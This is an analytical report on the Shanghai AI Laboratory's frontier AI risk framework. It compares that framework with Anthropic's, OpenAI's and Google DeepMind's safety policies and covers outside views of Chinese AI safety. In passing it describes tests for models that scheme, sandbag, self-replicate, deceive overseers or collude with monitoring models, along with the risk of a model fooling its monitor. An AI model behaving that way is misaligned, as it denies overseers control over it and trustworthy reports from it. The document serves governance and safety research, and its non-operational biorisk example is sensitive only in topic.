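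The company identifies the risk as misuse. In its scenario, a small group wants to grow a known pathogen. One member has taken some biology courses, but the group doesn't know why its experiments keep failing.

The company then defines its red and yellow lines. The red line is an outcome in which people use the model's help to release a pathogen and cause mass deaths. The yellow line is the scenario in which the model helps the group overcome the failures that would otherwise have stopped it. The company can start from Version 2.0's own red-line specifications for biological risks, but it still has to decide how much help is too much. Saving the group an afternoon probably shouldn't count, but saving it a year probably should.

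The E-T-C analysis looks like this:

- E: Anyone with an email address can use the chatbot. The company can watch for suspicious conversations and close accounts, which lowers the risk. Some of its users live in countries where sellers of synthetic DNA don't have to check their orders, which raises it.
- T: The group is an external malicious actor. It is patient and has some money, but little skill.
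- C: The model has hazardous knowledge and can correct laboratory procedures.

The company then looks for the bottleneck. The group could find many of the facts in a library, but it couldn't look up why last week's experiment failed. On this view, the 83% is more worrying than the 86%, even though it is lower. A biologist who thought the crucial facts were hard to find could reasonably conclude the opposite.

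Neither score proves that the model could help the group. A multiple-choice test lists the right answer among the options, but a beginner in a laboratory may not notice what went wrong or be able to describe it to a chatbot. So the company runs a trial in which beginners attempt a harmless procedure that needs similar skills. Half of them use the model with its safeguards switched off, in keeping with the definition of C. They succeed somewhat more often than the others, but most of them still fail.

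The company now chooses the yellow zone. Green would be hard to defend because the model matches experts on a relevant test, made some difference in the trial, and would be open to everyone. Red seems too severe because most of the beginners failed even at a harmless procedure and, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, the group would still need a laboratory and the pathogen.

The laboratory's team couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most models in 2025 and wanted detailed threat modelling before going further. Its biology tests gave mixed results. On the six-step scale in its summary table, the team gave the correction of laboratory procedures the same grade as cyber offence, where every model was in the green zone. It gave hazardous knowledge a worse grade, the same as persuasion. The knowledge test also counted a model's tendency to refuse, so that grade reflects the model's safeguards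 as well as what it knows. The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* doesn't settle the matter, because it covers only five areas and leaves out biology.

If a company treats a model as yellow whenever it can't rule yellow out, it will sometimes restrict a harmless model. Waiting for proof, however, could leave a dangerous one on the market. The yellow line is meant to give early warning, which favours caution here.

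Once the company has chosen yellow, it can't launch as planned. It adds filters that stop the public chatbot from giving detailed laboratory help with dangerous organisms. It gives the full version only to research institutions whose identity it has checked and that have said what they will use it for. Then it repeats the analysis. C is the same, because the model hasn't changed, but the group now has to get past a filter or an identity check to reach the most useful part of it. The company hires testers to try to get past both. They fail, and the company's review board authorises the release. If the testers had got past the filter in an afternoon, the board should have refused.

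If most of the beginners had succeeded, and experts had concluded that the same help would work for a dangerous pathogen, the company would have good reason to place the model in the red zone. Under the 2025 description, it would then have to suspend the release but could continue developing the model, perhaps to remove the dangerous knowledge.

In this example, the company made almost all of its judgements before it chose a zone. It decided on the scenario, the bottleneck, the trial and how much help was too much. After that, the rules are fairly firm, and a yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment whatever the company prefers. A company could avoid those requirements without breaking the rules by arguing that its model is green because beginners mostly failed and the facts are in the library anyway.

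### What changed in version 2.0

The July 2026 revision kept the basic design, including the stages and the definition of red lines as unacceptable outcomes. It differs most clearly in how specific its tools for the yellow zone are.

| | Version 1.0 (July 2025) | Version 2.0 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk families | Misuse, loss of control, accidents, systemic risks | Apparently the same four |
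| Subjects with red lines | Cyber offence; biological threats; large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation; loss of control | The same four, with chemical safety listed as well |
| Tools for the yellow zone | Stronger mitigations and controlled deployment | Identity checks, restrictions on inputs and outputs, oversight of deployment |
| Governance | A governance stage; periodic re-evaluation | Risk committees, review boards, lines of accountability |

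The details of version 2.0 come from Tse and colleagues. Most details of version 1.0 come from AI45Lab and the risk analysis report, which describe it only in outline, so differences between the columns may be smaller than they look. For instance, version 1.0 may well have included identity checks and review boards, which are ordinary tools.

Chemical safety may be only a minor addition. Version 2.0 has only four tables of red lines for its five subjects, so biology and chemistry probably share one.

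The 2025 tests split the risks into seven areas, a finer division than the red lines use. The laboratory's team tested scheming, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research separately, but all three fit under loss of control. Grouping them makes sense if the unacceptable outcome in each case is that nobody can stop the system. A developer would still need to test them separately, because a model that can copy itself isn't necessarily good at deception.

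Neither version of the framework sets a red line for collusion between AI systems, the only test area that fell under systemic risks. A developer that wanted a limit on collusion would have to write its own.

The red line for persuasion and the 2025 tests don't quite match. In both versions of the framework, the red line covers "large-scale" persuasion and "harmful" manipulation, so it depends on a campaign's size and effect as well as on whether a model can change someone's mind. In the tests, most models landed in the yellow zone because they were effective at influencing people, as advertisers, teachers and doctors also are. If the team had drawn its yellow line with scale and harm in mind, some of those models might have been green. That would resolve the awkward result from the first tests, provided that developers can measure scale and harm, which is much harder than asking people for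 their opinion before and after a conversation.

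## How it compares with Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies

The Shanghai framework is a template, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote rules for their own models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for example, commits the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Outsiders can cite that text if Anthropic breaks its commitment, but they can't hold a developer to the Shanghai framework in the same way until the developer adopts it.

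This makes it hard to rank the four documents. Strict advice is easy to give when the people who write it don't have to delay a launch if a model fails a test. But a template has to leave some details blank, so it would be unfair to mark down the Shanghai framework for not naming the executive who approves a release.

The companies' documents also contain some advice to others. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends some of its measures to the whole industry, since they would do little good if only one developer took them. It adds that the company's own adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic hoped its policy would be a prototype for other companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds models itself, so it could turn its guideline into a commitment by announcing that it will follow it.

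It is fairer to compare what a developer would have to do to follow each document to the letter. No published comparison of this kind seems to include the Shanghai framework, so this one rests on the texts. The company texts are the policies in force in July 2025: Anthropic's version 2.2, Google DeepMind's version 2.0, and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The texts for the Shanghai framework are the descriptions by its two authors and by Zhang and colleagues. These are much shorter than the companies' policies, so a detail missing from them may still be in the framework.

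### Which risks they cover

All four documents dealt with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that does AI research, but they differed a good deal on everything else. In the table, "tracked" means that OpenAI has set thresholds for the risk, and "research" means that it studies the risk but has not set thresholds.

| Risk | Shanghai framework | Anthropic 2.2 | OpenAI 2 | Google DeepMind 2.0 |
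|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Test area; red line for biological threats | Two thresholds | Tracked | One threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not among the seven test areas | Same thresholds as above | Research | Same threshold as above |
| Cyberattacks | Test area and red line | Under assessment, no threshold | Tracked | Two thresholds |
| AI research by AI | Test area | Two thresholds | Tracked | Two thresholds |
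| Persuasion | Test area and red line | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Self-replication | Test area, under the red line for loss of control | A checkpoint for further testing | Research | No threshold of its own |
| Deceiving overseers | Test area, under the red line for loss of control | No threshold of its own | Research | Two exploratory thresholds |
| Collusion between AI systems | Test area without a red line | Left out | Research, for collusion with overseeing models only | Left out |

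The widest gap is over persuasion. OpenAI included it in its first framework but dropped it in April 2025, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and said it would handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, its ban on political campaigning with its products, and its investigations of misuse. Anthropic left persuasion out for a different reason, explaining in a footnote that it recognised the risk but thought nobody yet understood it well enough to make commitments about it.

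The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, didn't accept OpenAI's argument. He agreed that society has to provide much of the answer to AI persuasion, but didn't think this relieved the company of responsibility. He also asked OpenAI's o3 model to assess the argument. Its response called the reasoning "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

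The laboratory's yellow-zone result for persuasion supports Anthropic's caution about setting thresholds before anyone knows how to measure the harm. But it also supports including persuasion in a policy, because the models were already good at changing people's minds, and a company that leaves persuasion out never has to decide how much of that ability is too much.

OpenAI's five criteria would also exclude much of what the Shanghai framework calls systemic risk. A society that slowly becomes dependent on AI may suffer badly, but the harm isn't immediate and may remain reversible for years.

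Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all downgraded self-replication as a risk between October 2024 and April 2025. The laboratory later gave this risk its own set of tests. Anthropic used to have a self-replication threshold that would have triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024 it replaced this with a checkpoint, which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint leads to more testing and better security, because Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind didn't need the stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind removed its separate category for autonomy in February 2025, judging that its new section on deceptive models covered most of the danger. In April, OpenAI moved self-replication from a tracked category to a research one.

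It isn't clear who was right. The laboratory had given its models a task in which copying was useful, while the companies asked whether a model could survive and spread despite people's efforts to stop it, which is a much harder test.

The laboratory and OpenAI also use "collusion" differently. The laboratory's test was about agents defrauding people, whereas OpenAI is concerned that a model might collude with another model that monitors it. A developer could have either problem without the other.

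Although the Shanghai framework is broader in some respects, its seven areas don't include nuclear or radiological weapons, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind cover along with biological and chemical ones (CBRN). OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research list, partly because nobody can study nuclear weapons properly without access to classified information.

### How they word their thresholds

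The Shanghai framework's lines refer to outcomes and scenarios, while the three companies mostly describe what a model can do and compare that with what people could do without the model. For biological weapons, Anthropic compares a model's help with the online resources available in 2023, OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with having no generative AI.

Zhang and colleagues quote one of the Shanghai framework's biological red lines: "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". It doesn't specify a baseline or how far barriers must fall. Even a good textbook lowers them a little, so the developer has to decide how much counts. The companies' wording is also imprecise, relying on adverbs such as "significantly". Anthropic admitted it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a confidential list of the CBRN capabilities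 that would concern it, and planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum.

The thresholds for AI research are easier to compare, because the companies put numbers on them. Anthropic estimates that "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better methods, grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. It gets this figure by multiplying three yearly growth rates:

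- 4.2 for the computing power used in training;
- 2.8 for more efficient algorithms;
- 3 for improvements made after training.

Anthropic's higher threshold is two years of progress in one year, which at a 35-fold increase per year is roughly a thousandfold increase. Google DeepMind set its first threshold at a substantial acceleration of AI progress over the 2020–2024 rate, giving a doubling as its example. The two companies chose about the same speed, although they measure it differently. OpenAI set its highest threshold at a fivefold speed-up lasting several months, so that a new generation of models might take four weeks. Its lower threshold is a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

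In this area, the laboratory tested models for hidden goals rather than for how much they could speed up research. A model with no hidden goals that tripled the pace of research would therefore do well on the laboratory's tests but trigger a warning under Google DeepMind's policy. Developers could sensibly run both kinds of test.

Among the companies, Meta comes closest to the Shanghai framework's approach. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a report card on AI companies, reviewers described Meta's thresholds as the only outcome-based ones. They also thought Meta had set the trigger for safeguards too high. This is a risk with outcome-based thresholds, because a developer can always argue that a capable model is still several steps away from a disaster. The Shanghai framework's yellow lines are meant to prevent that, but they work only if developers set them early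 enough.

Like the Shanghai framework, Anthropic and OpenAI look at what a model can do without its safeguards. Anthropic tests a model without the safety training that might hide its abilities, and OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses. Anthropic is more specific about when to test again than the Shanghai framework, which recommends "periodic" testing. Anthropic retests when a model's effective compute has grown fourfold or when six months of other improvements have accumulated.

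### What a developer has to do after crossing one

OpenAI's policy has the clearest requirement to stop. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, the company must halt further development until it has determined what safeguards would be adequate. If a model reaches "High", the company may continue development under tighter security but can't release it until it has safeguards against the relevant harm.

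However, the critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI sets the Critical thresholds very high, and that the order to halt exists because the company hasn't yet designed the safeguards. The review also criticizes the policy for giving too little detail on how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and notes that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against a model that is itself untrustworthy.

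Anthropic's policy requires the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is safely below it. The company must then apply stricter safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). If it can't put these in place at once, it may use quicker substitutes that protect equally well. Failing that, it must withdraw the model from use or, where the problem is security, delete the weights. It must also pause the training of any model that is at least as capable until the security is ready. Anthropic expected to need these last measures rarely.

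Google DeepMind's policy is the least definite. When a model reaches an "alert threshold", set below the dangerous level, the company draws up a response plan, which "may" include pausing release or development. Its firmest rule is that a model that has reached a dangerous level can't be released publicly until an internal governance body approves a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The rule doesn't cover releases with significant restrictions on users, so a trial with selected customers could come before that approval.

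The Shanghai framework's red zone calls for suspending development, deployment or both. This is firmer than Google DeepMind's policy, which uses the word "may", but weaker than OpenAI's, which calls for a halt. It is also weaker than what some researchers mean by a red line. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes a way to grade such policies, states that a developer whose system crosses a red line "must pause AI progress" and reassess how to make it safe.

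The companies' policies offer less protection against a deceptive model. Google DeepMind plans to have an automated monitor read a model's written reasoning once the model can get around basic oversight. For a model that could also fool the monitor, its policy lists only "future work". If a model deliberately does badly in tests, OpenAI must either find a way to measure its real performance or assume a cautious upper limit. The Shanghai laboratory looked for the same behaviour, and a developer using its framework could usefully adopt OpenAI's rule.

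#### Protecting the weights

Safeguards on a chatbot don't help if someone copies the model and runs it without them. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders from stealing the model. It doesn't cover states that specifically target the company, or roughly ten other groups with comparable resources. In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the model's weights. It expected security and related work to need 5–10% of its staff.

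Google DeepMind sets security levels using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, on which higher levels stop more capable attackers. It recommends level 2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for those that greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it entirely. The level for biological weapons is fairly low because the amateurs who would benefit most from such a model probably couldn't steal it. That reasoning seems weak, since someone more skilled could steal the model and publish it. OpenAI instead lists security practices, including strict limits on staff access, round-the-clock monitoring and regular audits by outside firms.

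According to Tse and colleagues, crossing a yellow line in the Shanghai framework calls for better security as well as better safety, but they don't say which attackers the developer has to keep out. A company that wanted to apply the framework seriously could add Anthropic's list or RAND's scale to its own version.

### A model that helps a novice make a biological weapon

Suppose a company's tests leave little doubt that people with an undergraduate science degree can produce a known pathogen with a new model's help, and nearly always fail without it. The model can't design new pathogens or do laboratory work on its own.

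This model would reach Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold, which covers significant help to people with a basic technical background. Anthropic assumes that these people have money and up to a year, but no special expertise. It would need the full ASL-3 safeguards for both deployment and security. For deployment, Anthropic would build several layers of defence, have testers try to break through them, and show that it could fix any weakness quickly. It might still give vetted researchers a version with fewer restrictions. It would have to tell the US government that the model needed stronger protection, and it would check that the model was well short of the next threshold, which covers help to state weapons programmes.

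OpenAI would class the model as High because it gives a "novice" meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI could keep training it under the required security. Before releasing it, OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. These could include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for people who get past the refusals, or limiting access to trusted users. If the model could also help an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen, it would be Critical, and OpenAI would have to halt development.

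Google DeepMind's threshold is met when an actor with few resources gains a substantially greater ability to cause a mass-casualty event. This example would probably meet it if the pathogen spread from person to person. The company would then need a safety case before general release, and its policy recommends level 2 security.

Under the Shanghai framework, the answer depends on how one reads the red line. On a literal reading, the model has already crossed it by lowering the barriers to acquiring a harmful biological agent, and the company must suspend development or release. If the red line is an actual outcome, as the framework's general definition suggests, the company could argue that the novices still need a laboratory and materials. It might then choose yellow, which allows a controlled release with stronger safeguards. Red is the better choice here because the novices succeed with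 the model and fail without it. Scores on WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues name for this risk, wouldn't be enough to decide between red and yellow.

None of the four documents would let the company add this model to a public chatbot as it stands, but all of them would allow some kind of release once the safeguards were good enough. A company that rated the model red under the Shanghai framework might face a stricter rule at first than under the other three. One that rated it yellow would probably end up with much the same filters and identity checks as under OpenAI's policy, but with less guidance on protecting the weights.

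Anthropic thought that if it published a model's weights, its safeguards might never pass their tests, because anyone could retrain the model to remove them. Google DeepMind was more flexible, saying that it might adjust the security it recommended if the benefits of open release outweighed the risks.

### Who decides, who checks and who can change the rules

| | Shanghai framework | Anthropic 2.2 | OpenAI 2 | Google DeepMind 2.0 |
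|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Risk committees and review boards in the company, as described for version 2.0 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council |
| Role of the board | Left to the developer | The board hears of a decision before release | A board committee oversees decisions; the board may reverse them | Not mentioned |
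| Outside review | No fixed requirement in the published descriptions | Yearly review of whether the company followed its procedures | Outside testing if the company thinks it necessary and feasible; security audits | Outside testers where needed |
| Changes to the document | New versions from the two authors | The board approves them; publication before they take effect | The advisory group recommends, and leadership decides | Periodic review; publication of major changes |

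Company executives make the decision under all three policies. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without them. The policy says the group can't "filibuster". Anthropic informs its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that it consults about changes to the policy, but neither has to approve a release.

Anthropic's yearly outside review was the firmest of its kind, but it covers only procedure, so a company could complete every step, draw the wrong conclusion about a model and still pass. Staff provide another check, since Anthropic's employees can report violations anonymously and OpenAI has a policy for raising concerns.

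The Shanghai framework's force at a company depends on how the company fills in the template. The company could give a review board real power to stop a launch, or it could fill the board with the chief executive's friends. When Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI issue a new version, a company that adopted the old one has to decide for itself whether to follow. A company that wrote its own version could weaken the rules without anyone's approval, unless it also copied something like Anthropic's requirement that the board approve changes and that they be made public before they take effect.

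The companies' policies leave room to relax safeguards in response to other developers' models, which matters more than most of these details. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, found that six companies, including these three, indicate that they consider how much risk their models add to that posed by competitors' models. Anthropic says it might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more careful than the rival. Google DeepMind might adjust its security levels if similar models were widely available and hadn't demonstrably contributed to severe harm.

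These clauses partly undo the fixed baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help to a novice against the tools of 2021, so a rival's model doesn't affect whether OpenAI's own model counts as dangerous, though it may affect how OpenAI responds to the danger. A shared guideline is in principle a better solution, because no developer would need to match a careless rival if every developer used it. The companies have these clauses because they don't expect every developer to use one.

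### What has changed since July 2025

Google DeepMind moved closest to the Shanghai framework. It replaced its policy with version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* on 22 September 2025, two months after the launch in Shanghai, and with version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article in a newsletter about frontier risk, the policy now covers harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, alongside CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Its second group of risks covers AI research and misalignment, meaning models that don't pursue the goals their developers intended. Google DeepMind's policy now differs less from the Shanghai framework on persuasion, but it still has no separate category for collusion between AI agents.

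Anthropic rewrote its policy more thoroughly. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February, saying it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of experience. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4. The first chapter of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now a set of recommendations for the whole industry, and the notes on its AI Safety Levels are in an appendix. Because part of the document is advice, it is now more like the Shanghai framework. The company's own plans are in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", which it updates as it meets its goals. In April, for instance, it replaced the goal of launching some ambitious research projects with more detailed goals for those projects.

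The gap between Anthropic's policy and the Shanghai framework on outside review has grown. Under version 2.2, Anthropic only commissioned a check on its procedures. It now publishes risk reports, and its policy has detailed rules on how external reviewers are chosen, what they can see and what their reviews must contain. Since version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request such a review and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's change notes. Version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework came out in the same month as Anthropic's version 3.4. Tse and colleagues' account of the Shanghai framework's governance describes committees and boards inside a company.

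OpenAI's policy is harder to compare because version 2 of its Preparedness Framework may no longer give a full picture of its rules. METR still listed that version as current in December 2025. In June 2026, Samadi's *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* compared several companies' documents and treated an OpenAI "Frontier Governance Framework" as separate from the Preparedness Framework.

### How outsiders have graded these policies

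The published comparisons are mostly about companies. METR looks for elements that the policies share and doesn't score them. Its list includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, so it isn't limited to American developers. The Shanghai framework isn't on the list, which fits METR's focus on policies that developers publish for their own models.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies from A+ to F. It looks beyond their policies, surveying them about whistleblowing, outside testing and their own staff's use of new models. The Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest. Anthropic led in five of the six areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment because it runs a broader set of tests.

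Companies could rank high in the index without satisfying its reviewers. In the December 2025 edition, the Institute found that more companies were testing for severe risks, but that the tests covered too few risks and had weak validity, and that the external reviews were "far from independent". The Shanghai framework also falls short on external review, so it differs from the companies' policies here only in degree.

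In November 2025, the Institute also published detailed tables comparing eight companies' practices with the European Union's code of practice. Separate tables cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. These headings are close to the Shanghai framework's stages, so the framework could fairly easily be added as a ninth column. Some cells would stay empty, though, because under the code companies should assign responsibility for risks at every level of the organisation, and no guideline can do that for them.

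*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. This makes its judgements easier to check than a single grade, but the result depends on the weights. Giving most weight to the range of risks would favour the Shanghai framework, while giving most weight to named decision-makers would favour Anthropic's.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international standards for risk management. The Shanghai framework might do well in such a comparison, because its separate stages for identifying, analysing and evaluating risks follow the order of ISO 31000, the general international standard, more closely than the companies' policies do, although this doesn't make its thresholds more precise.

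The framework is absent from METR's list and the Institute's 2025 tables because they assessed companies and no company had submitted it as its own policy, not because it was graded poorly. The Institute's tables do include DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba Cloud, but their columns are headed only by the company's name, while the other five also give the title and date of the company's safety framework. If one of the three Chinese companies adopted the Shanghai framework as its own policy, the Institute would have a document to grade.

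## What outside observers took it to show

Outside readers have drawn three conclusions from the framework and the risk analysis report: that Chinese and Western researchers now study the same risks, that they use the same methods, and that China takes severe AI risk seriously. Commentators tend to infer one from another, but each needs different evidence.

- To show that researchers study the same risks, it is enough to compare lists of tests, as long as the lists come from more than one laboratory in each country.
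- To show that they use the same methods, somebody has to compare the procedures, and preferably have both sides test the same model to see whether they get the same answer.
- To show that China takes the risks seriously, one needs cases in which somebody gave up money, time or a product launch for the sake of safety. One also has to decide whether "China" means a laboratory, the companies or the Communist Party's leaders.

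### Do they study the same risks?

Others repeat a comparison made by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter about AI research. In *Import AI 422*, published on 28 July 2025, two days after the launch in Shanghai, Clark (2025) went through the risk analysis report test by test. He found "almost a 1:1 overlap" between the risks it covers and those in the system cards of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the documents in which these companies describe their tests of new models. He found this reassuring. He did not assess the framework's procedure or its rules for the three zones.

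Clark seems to be right on the narrow point about risks. The overlap is weakest for persuasion and collusion, which the three companies' policies mostly left out at the time, but other Western researchers were studying persuasion. The same issue of the newsletter covers experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, in which 76,977 people each talked to one of 19 models. The laboratory's persuasion experiment had about 9,000 participants. Clark noticed that both teams found a model's size alone didn't determine how persuasive it was.

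He also noticed that the laboratory's team had reported no test of whether models follow party doctrine, though many Chinese companies run such tests on their own models.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Clark had no obvious motive to flatter one of them. However, he was measuring the overlap against a list of risks that his own company had helped draw up, and he may have been pleased to find others using it.

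The headline of his newsletter, "China cares about the same safety risks as us", claims more than his text, where he mentions only "some agreement across Chinese and Western researchers". The 36 people credited in the risk analysis report can't be taken to represent China as a whole. There is a little evidence from elsewhere in the country. Zhang and colleagues describe a November 2025 report in which CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tested fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two of them high risk. One of CAICT's concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from a model. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and cyber offence too, but it hasn't published the results.

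This was a recent change. Shortly before the framework came out, *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 policy documents from the two countries. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, it found that American developers defined dangerous capabilities and tested for them, while Chinese developers acknowledged the practice but had not adopted it systematically.

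### Do they use the same methods?

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a guest commentary written after the conference, credits Clark with noting convergence "in both risks studied and methods used". It adds that the laboratory used Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. Zhang and colleagues cite AI Frontiers when they suggest that some technical safety practices may be converging even where regulation is not. The three accounts therefore rest mostly on Clark's newsletter article, plus the detail about Inspect.

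Clark was less impressed by the methods than this suggests. He noted that the team had borrowed its test for hidden goals from Anthropic and Redwood Research, an American safety organisation. But he thought two other experiments were not well constructed, because the test of honesty under pressure mostly measured sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, and the sandbagging test mostly measured how well a model follows instructions. He declined to discuss the results of either.

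If Clark is right about sandbagging, the laboratory and Western developers use the same word, but their methods have less in common. When a model does badly because its instructions steer it to, the result doesn't show that it would hide its abilities on its own initiative.

The use of Inspect is better evidence, but it doesn't prove much, because anyone can download the software without the institute's involvement. Inspect makes a test easier for foreign researchers to rerun, but the testers still have to choose the questions, decide how hard to push the model and judge what score counts as dangerous. These are the decisions on which two laboratories are most likely to differ.

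Chinese and American researchers who use the same tests can also make the same mistakes. If a multiple-choice test exaggerates how much a model could help a terrorist, both groups will reach the same wrong conclusion. The biology tests that Clark lists are all sets of questions. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI also run human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help. Such studies would provide the most valuable evidence, but the overlap is smallest there, since Clark's summary mentions none in biology.

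An even larger difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI can hold back the models they test, while the laboratory tested other developers' models that were already on the market. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended the conference in 2025 and 2026, argues in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, that a proper evaluation needs access to things like intermediate versions of a model and its internal activity. He considers the laboratory perhaps the most capable evaluator in China because it trains large models itself, but he found little public evidence that it could demand early access to models from Alibaba or DeepSeek. Its tests could therefore describe the models on the market quite well without affecting which models were released.

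### Does China take severe risks seriously?

AI Frontiers calls the framework and the tests a significant step, because Chinese researchers had previously done little work on strategic deception or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. But it judges Chinese safety work to be far less mature than American work, in both technical research and policy, and warns against mistaking relative progress for a high level of concern.

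The AI Frontiers article is mainly about the China AI Safety and Development Association, which organised the conference's safety plenary. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a member, and Zhou Bowen is among the association's leaders. In 2024 the Party called for an "AI safety supervision system", which many observers expected to become an institute that tested models. AI Frontiers found that the association was instead a body for talking to foreigners, with no staff or budget of its own. It concluded that safety came second to growth, and that the association had so far done little of substance about global-scale risks.

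Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) made much the same case in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, published in June, a month before the framework. Drawing on dozens of interviews, they thought that some of the association's experts were genuinely worried about catastrophe. They suspected that the government's support had more to do with wanting a seat in international discussions. They proposed the July conference as an early test of whether top leaders would engage with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow.

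By that standard the result was mixed. According to Concordia AI, Premier Li Qiang said that humanity should always control AI, but his main messages were very similar to the previous year's. The number of forums on AI safety and governance rose only from 15 to 16. The revised industry commitments include a new promise to assess the misuse of AI in high-risk settings, but they do not define the risks and no longer mention agents or robots. AI Frontiers adds that DeepSeek was missing from the new round of commitments, which is hard to reconcile with Concordia AI's account that five companies joined the original seventeen.

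Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful, and read the framework as a sign of "a shift in the ecosystem's approach to safety", away from content moderation and towards catastrophic risk. This is a lot to conclude from one document, and a Chinese example helps their case for making such frameworks compulsory. But co-author Miles Kodama wrote in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a blog post about their paper, that he was nearly as worried about a catastrophe from Chinese models as from American ones.

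#### One laboratory is not an industry

Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, not the laboratory, build most of the Chinese models that people use. Alvin Wang Graylin, who also reported from the 2026 conference, found that the leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance and give little priority to loss of control. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results.

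Triolo left the same conference impressed by how much Chinese thinking on safety had matured. The two accounts are compatible, because Graylin is mostly judging companies and regulators, while Triolo is judging research institutes. Triolo says Shanghai builds the tools for testing models, while groups in Beijing work out which risks to test for. The framework therefore looks like fair evidence about a growing research community but weak evidence about the companies.

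The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a podcast recorded after its host spent two weeks in the country, offers two defenses of the companies. The first is that the gap is partly an effect of averaging, since OpenAI and Anthropic raise the American figure and other American developers are much closer to the Chinese ones. The second, which is the host's guess, is that Chinese companies may see setting standards as the government's job and think it presumptuous to publish their own. That doesn't really excuse the companies that promised in Seoul to publish a framework and never did. Graylin's contacts gave a third explanation, that American limits on chip exports leave Chinese developers with less computing power for safety tests. This may be true, though the people who say so also want access to the chips.

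#### Borrowed vocabulary is not shared practice

Alex Colville made this objection two days after Clark's newsletter. Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) described an "imagined convergence" and named Clark among those who believed in it. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials have often used it to mean social stability.

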